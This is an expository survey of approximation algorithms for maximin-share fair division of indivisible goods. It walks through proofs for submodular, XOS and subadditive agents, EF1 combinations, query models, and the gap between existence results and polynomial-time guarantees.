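In *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division*, Barman and Krishnamurthy (2017) gave the first constant guarantee for submodular agents. They proved that a 1/10-MMS allocation always exists and that a simple round-robin algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

Ghodsi and colleagues raised the fraction to 1/3. Scale each agent's values so that her maximin share is 1. Any agent who values a single good at 1/3 or more takes it and leaves, which never lowers the maximin shares of the others. The algorithm then starts from an arbitrary allocation of the remaining goods and gives it a score:

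$$\sum_i \min\{v_i(A_i),\ 2/3\}$$

While the worst-off agent has less than 1/3, the algorithm searches for a good that raises the score when moved to her. The score counts each agent's value only up to 2/3, so giving more to an agent who already has that much does not raise it.

Such a good always exists. Each of the n parts of the worst-off agent's maximin partition is worth at least 1 to her, so adding a whole part to her bundle would gain her more than 2/3. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding the part's goods separately sum to at least as much, so the separate gains over all n parts total more than 2n/3. The losses from removing each good of a bundle separately sum to at most the bundle's capped value, so the other n − 1 agents lose at most 2(n − 1)/3. Total gains exceed total losses by more than 2/3, and there are at most m goods, so at least one move raises the score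 by more than 2/(3m). Since the score never exceeds 2n/3, an algorithm that always makes the best move needs fewer than nm moves, which is fewer than 600 for ten agents and 60 goods.

The maximin partition appears only in the proof, so the algorithm can test all 60 goods without knowing which part any of them belongs to. It needs the maximin shares for scaling, but it can estimate them as Li and Vetta's algorithm does. The 1/3 guarantee can therefore be achieved in polynomial time with value queries.

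Gilad Ben Uziahu and Uriel Feige later reached 10/27 with a bidding procedure that also uses capped valuations. Boehmer cites this as the best earlier factor for agents with identical valuations. Such agents can always get their full maximin share by dividing up the parts of their common maximin partition, so 10/27 can only be a guarantee about what an algorithm finds. Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) also describe the result as an algorithm in *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications*. For submodular agents in general, then, an algorithm attains the best fraction proved to exist.

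Chekuri and colleagues reach a slightly lower fraction, (1 − 1/e)/2 or about 0.316, by a different method, also using only value queries. They let agents hold fractions of goods. An agent's value for her fractions is her average value for a random bundle that includes each good with probability equal to her fraction of it. If everybody holds 1/n of every good, each agent's average is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of her maximin share. A graph links each agent to the goods she holds any part of. If the graph has a cycle, the agents on it can trade fractions until the cycle breaks, without lowering anyone's average.

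Once no cycles remain, the algorithm can give each shared good whole to one agent so that each agent loses at most one of them. If goods worth the target α or more have already been removed, each agent keeps at least 1 − 1/e − α, which equals α when α = (1 − 1/e)/2. When every good is worth only a tiny fraction of every maximin share, the loss is close to zero and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, which is also the NP-hardness limit.

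### EF1 and a constant fraction together

None of these algorithms controls envy, and an envy-free allocation can still be poor by the MMS standard. Suppose 100 goods form a ten-by-ten grid, and the first agent values a bundle at the number of rows it touches. Her maximin share is 10, because she can split the goods into ten columns that each touch every row. Each of the other nine agents values only the goods in one row, and these nine rows are different. If those agents receive the rows they value and the first agent receives the remaining row, nobody envies anybody, but the first agent's bundle is worth only 1 to her.

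Feige and Fine change envy-cycle elimination in two ways to avoid both bad examples. Each agent first receives her favourite of the goods left, and the remaining goods then arrive in random order. The first change rules out the case in which nine agents take all the large goods after everybody has a small one. The second makes it very unlikely that the bundles line up with the rows of the grid.

Apart from bundles of a single good, which need separate treatment, the first change ensures that the good whose removal ends an agent's envy is worth no more to her than her own bundle. Every other bundle is then worth at most twice as much to her as her own, and all n together are worth at most 2n − 1 times as much. Her own bundle must therefore have a high value for her if the n bundles together do. The random order gives them a high total value by making each part of her maximin partition contribute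 a fixed amount on average, whichever bundles its goods end up in. She therefore gets about 22% of her maximin share on average, and a bound on random fluctuations shows that, with high probability, all agents get at least about 14% of theirs.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time and asks agents only which of two bundles they prefer. It does not extend to XOS agents, for whom a random order has at best an exponentially small chance of giving everybody a constant fraction. A suitable order might still exist in every instance, but random sampling would almost never find it.

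### XOS agents: from 1/5 to 5/16

Moving goods one at a time can fail for XOS agents. In the budget example, an agent who holds good a benefits from b and c only if she gets both. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore move whole sets of goods in their proof that XOS agents can always get 1/5.

The proof first gives away any single good worth 1/5 or more, then caps values at 2/5. For each part of the worst-off agent's maximin partition, some additive function never exceeds her valuation and gives the part a value of at least 1. Every remaining good is worth less than 1/5, so collecting goods from a part until this function reaches 2/5 uses less than 3/5 and leaves at least 2/5. The n parts therefore split into 2n sets worth at least 2/5 each. If the agent's bundle is worth less than 1/5 to her, adding any one of these sets would raise her capped value by more than 1/5, so her gains across all 2n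 sets sum to more than 2n/5. For XOS valuations, the losses from removing disjoint sets separately from a bundle sum to at most the bundle's value, so the other agents' losses sum to at most 2(n − 1)/5. Giving her at least one of the sets therefore raises the score.

An algorithm that doesn't know the maximin partition can't list these 2n sets, and checking every subset is impractical because 60 goods have about 10¹⁸ of them. Ghodsi and colleagues instead find a suitable set with a demand query, but to do so they lower the target to 1/8 and the cap to 1/4.

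1. XOS queries show how much each good contributes to its current holder's capped value. Over the n − 1 other agents, the contributions add up to at most (n − 1)/4.
2. The algorithm prices each good at 3n/(n − 1) times its contribution, so all the goods together cost at most 3n/4. The cheapest part of the worst-off agent's maximin partition then costs at most 3/4 and has a surplus of at least 1/4.
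3. A demand query returns a set with at least this surplus, without any knowledge of the partition.
4. An XOS query divides the value of that set among its goods. The algorithm takes goods in order of value per unit of price until they are worth 1/4. Their value is then below 3/8, and so is their price.

In each move, the agent gains more than 1/8, and the others together lose less than (3/8) / (3n/(n − 1)) = 1/8 − 1/(8n). The score therefore rises by more than 1/(8n) per move, so polynomially many moves are enough.

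If the input lists the additive functions of an XOS valuation, a program can answer all these queries quickly. To answer a demand query, it selects the goods worth more than their price under each function, then keeps the selection with the largest surplus. But as *Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations* (2023) notes, the list may be too long to use in practice. For a budget agent, it can be exponentially long, and demand queries are NP-hard to answer from the sizes and values alone.

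Later work raised the existence guarantee much further than the algorithmic one. Masoud and Saeed Seddighin were the first to improve on 1/5. A further proof reached 3/13, or about 0.231. It again caps values and splits the parts of maximin partitions, so it needs the partitions too. Feige and Vadim Grinberg then proved 4/17, or about 0.235. Their result holds even for the anyprice share, the most an agent can secure with 1/n of the money when somebody else sets the prices. This is at least her maximin share, because at any prices she can afford the cheapest part of her maximin partition. An algorithm for this share would have to estimate what she can secure at the worst possible prices. Feige and Grinberg also reached 11/40 for large n.

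In November 2026, Li and Sun proved a 5/16 guarantee for any number of agents, after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and GPT 6. Their proof assigns goods in fractions and then rounds to whole goods, and an agent can lose one good in the rounding. To keep that loss small, each agent makes a "choice" with three components: a few goods that she will receive whole, an additive function on the other goods, and a threshold that her fractional value must exceed to cover the loss.

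The proof uses random draws to define each agent's share of a good. Each agent draws a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and multiplies it by her additive value for the good. Her share is the probability that her product is the largest. If two agents value a good at 2 and 1, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3. A potential function adds up the expected largest product for every good that nobody receives whole, and subtracts the thresholds. At the combination of choices that maximizes this function, every agent exceeds her threshold.

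An algorithm that carried this out would need each agent's maximin partition, additive functions for subsets of its parts, and a fast way to find the best combination of choices. If each of ten agents had only 100 choices, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. Li and Sun aim only to prove existence, and 1/8 remains the polynomial-time guarantee.

### Between XOS and subadditive valuations

Li and Sun also examine where the constant guarantees stop holding as valuations become more general. In an XOS valuation, the goods in any bundle can be priced so that the prices add up to the bundle's value and no part of the bundle is priced above its own value. Kiril Bangachev and S. Matthew Weinberg weakened this condition by pricing groups of goods and requiring prices only when the bundle is split into at most q groups.

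The earlier subadditive valuation, in which each good is worth 2, each pair is worth 3 and all three goods are worth 5, meets the condition for q = 2, with a price of 2 for one good and 3 for the other two together. It fails for q = 3, where each good has its own price, because any two prices can total at most 3, so all three can total at most 4.5, which is less than 5. The condition gives the subadditive valuations when q = 2 and the XOS valuations when q = m. Li and Sun prove that a 1/4-MMS allocation exists if q is at least 2n, and a 1/6-MMS allocation if q is at least n. For q = 2, the fraction they prove shrinks as n grows, though extremely slowly.

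### Subadditive agents: bidding in layers

The proof for subadditive agents first builds a bundle for each agent worth at least half her maximin share, allowing different agents' bundles to overlap. It builds them in layers, with no overlap within a layer. Agents who receive a bundle drop out, and all the goods become available again for the next layer. Each good is in at most one bundle per layer, so fewer layers mean less overlap to resolve at the end.

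An earlier lemma by Masoud and Saeed Seddighin provides the first three layers. Li and Sun then let the remaining u agents bid for goods. Each agent splits one unit of money equally among ℓ trials. In each trial, she picks one of the n parts of her maximin partition at random and bids on its goods. Each good goes to the agent with the highest total bid on it.

The other u − 1 agents have at most u − 1 units to spend, and her n parts are disjoint. If n is at least 4ℓ(u − 1), the others can bid more than half of her budget for one trial on at most half of her parts. On each remaining part, a suitable random strategy wins half the part's value with probability at least 1/2. A trial therefore fails with probability at most 3/4, and all ℓ trials fail with probability at most (3/4)^ℓ. As fewer agents remain, each can make more trials, so the number of agents without a bundle falls rapidly. The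 next table shows what these bounds give for a million agents.

| Layer | Trials per agent | Agents still without a bundle, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 500,000 |
| 2 | – | 166,666 |
| 3 | – | 23,809 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,340 |
| 5 | 186 | 0 |

In general, 1 + log* n layers are enough. A rounding theorem by Feige then makes the bundles disjoint. If each good belongs to at most D bundles, where D is a power of two, every agent keeps at least 1/D of her bundle's value, minus (D − 1)/D times the value of its best good. Here D = 8, the bundles are worth at least 1/2, and every remaining good is worth less than the target α, so the final value is at least 1/16 − 7α/8, which equals α when α = 1/30.

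The guarantee stays at 1/30 for any realistic number of agents above 16. For smaller groups, the simple EF1 bound can be better. With ten agents, the layered proof gives 1/14, while envy-cycle elimination gives 1/10 in polynomial time.

### The exponential steps in the bidding proof

The random bidding strategy comes from a two-player game. To bid on a part with s goods, each player distributes at most s equal units of money among the goods. Ties count as wins for both, so at least one player wins each good, and by subadditivity at least one player succeeds in winning at least half the part's value. If both draw their bids from the same distribution, each succeeds with probability at least 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some distribution succeeds with at least that probability against every bid in the game. Adding one unit to the bid on each good turns ties into clear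 wins, so the strategy needs twice its opponents' money.

A part with $s$ goods allows $\binom{2s}{s}$ strategies, one for each way to distribute the units. To find the right distribution, the algorithm has to solve a system of linear inequalities with one unknown and one inequality per strategy. Ten agents with 60 goods may have parts of only six goods each, which allow 924 strategies, but the number grows exponentially with the size of a part. Two goods allow 6 strategies, ten allow 184,756, and 25 allow 126 trillion.

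Li and Sun write the whole proof as an algorithm, which takes the maximin partitions as input and contains three more exhaustive searches. For the first three layers, it tries partial allocations until one serves enough agents. With ten agents and 60 goods, there are 11⁶⁰ partial allocations, or about 3 × 10⁶². For the later layers, it searches the possible outcomes of the bidding for one that leaves few agents without a bundle. Finally, it tries ways to make the bundles disjoint until one satisfies Feige's inequality.

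Some of this work seems avoidable. Instead of listing the outcomes of the bidding, an algorithm could draw one at random. At least half of all draws leave no more than about twice the average number of agents unserved, so a few attempts would normally be enough, although the layers would shrink the group a little more slowly. An appendix to the paper replaces the first three layers with bidding, which raises the bound on the number of layers to 19 + log* n. For a million agents, D is then 32 and the guarantee falls from 1/30 to 1/126. The game, the final rounding and the maximin partitions would still need fast replacements.

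### Three or four subadditive agents

Christodoulou and colleagues proved that, for up to four subadditive agents, an allocation exists that gives each agent at least 1/2 of her maximin share. The proof for three agents uses very little besides their maximin partitions. The first agent uses her partition into three parts, while the second and third each merge two of their three parts, leaving them with two parts each.

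1. Divide the goods along the second agent's two parts. By subadditivity, each of the first agent's three parts keeps at least half its value on one side or the other. For at least two of them it is the same side. The opposite side is a complete part of the second agent's.
2. Divide that complete part along the third agent's two parts. At least one of the two pieces is worth half the part to the second agent, and she takes it.
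3. The remaining goods still contain one complete part of the third agent's and two disjoint sets, each worth half a part to the first agent. The first agent divides these goods into two bundles with one of the sets in each, and the third agent chooses.

Given each agent's maximin partition, the procedure above needs only about ten value queries. Without these partitions, the best polynomial-time guarantee from EF1 is 1/3 of the maximin share for three agents and 1/4 for four. Approximate partitions do not help. Running envy-cycle elimination on three copies of one agent gives a partition whose parts are worth at least 1/3 of her maximin share, and the procedure would then guarantee only half of that, or 1/6.

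### Identical agents and approximate partitions

When agents have identical valuations, finding an approximate maximin share allocation is the same problem as finding an approximate maximin partition. An allocation that gives every agent their full maximin share always exists in this case, so the gap between what exists and what polynomial-time algorithms guarantee is entirely computational.

For submodular valuations, Boehmer's algorithm achieves the 2/5 guarantee mentioned earlier. It first gives each agent one of the n most valuable goods. It then repeatedly makes the assignment that adds the most value, ignoring agents who already have 2/5 of the maximin share. It finds the value of the maximin share by binary search.

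With a target of 1/3, the proof is short. Suppose an agent ends below the target. She was always eligible to receive more goods, so each good that went to another agent added at least as much value to that agent's bundle as it would add to her final bundle. The gains she would get from adding each of those goods separately therefore total at most the value of the other agents' bundles. Each of those bundles is worth at most 2/3, because an agent stops at 1/3 and no remaining good is worth more than 1/3. But for each of the n parts, taken separately, to raise her to the full maximin share, the gains would have to total more than 2n/3. Raising the target to 2/5 requires studying more closely how goods would have to move to turn the greedy allocation into the best one.

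Value queries are not enough for XOS and subadditive valuations, as a small change to the earlier example with 1,000 hidden bundles of 1,000 goods shows. If every agent has the additive functions for all 1,000 hidden bundles, all valuations are identical and the maximin share is 1,000. The chance that a given query reveals anything rises by a factor of at most 1,000 and is still below one in 10¹⁵. If an algorithm makes a trillion queries, they will almost certainly reveal nothing, and it will leave some agent with at most a tenth of her maximin share.

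Demand queries help when agents have identical subadditive valuations. Chen and colleagues report that Siddharth Barman and Ranjani Sundaram used them in a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a factor of 40. The algorithm also covers XOS agents, but the 1/8 algorithm is better for them if XOS queries are also available.

The factor-40 algorithm can also estimate the maximin shares of subadditive agents whose valuations differ. Dividing each agent's values by her estimated share turns the MMS problem into maximising the value of the worst-off agent, which the algorithm of Chen and colleagues solves to within a factor of O(√n). By Li and Sun's theorem, the best possible value is not too small, so every agent gets a fraction of her maximin share on the order of 1/(√n log* n), which is better than 1/n for large n.

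Approximate partitions are less useful when a method also loses value in later steps. In *Single-or-Sample*, Chawla, Huang and colleagues (2026) study agents who arrive one at a time and must receive their goods on arrival. Their method for XOS agents starts from maximin partitions, and they identify computing maximin shares and partitions as the remaining bottleneck. If an approximate partition guarantees a fraction β of the maximin share and the rest of the method guarantees a fraction α of the value it starts from, the agent is guaranteed a fraction αβ of the maximin share.

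For XOS agents, even if every other step of Li and Sun's 5/16 proof had a fast version, using the 1/8 partitions would make this product 5/128, or about 0.039. That is less than a third of what the 1/8 algorithm already achieves. Beating 1/8 this way would require first finding partitions worth more than 2/5 of the maximin share. For hereditary valuations with shared feasible sets, where Hummel's algorithm builds its bundles directly instead of starting from a partition, the gap is only between 1/2 and 2/5.
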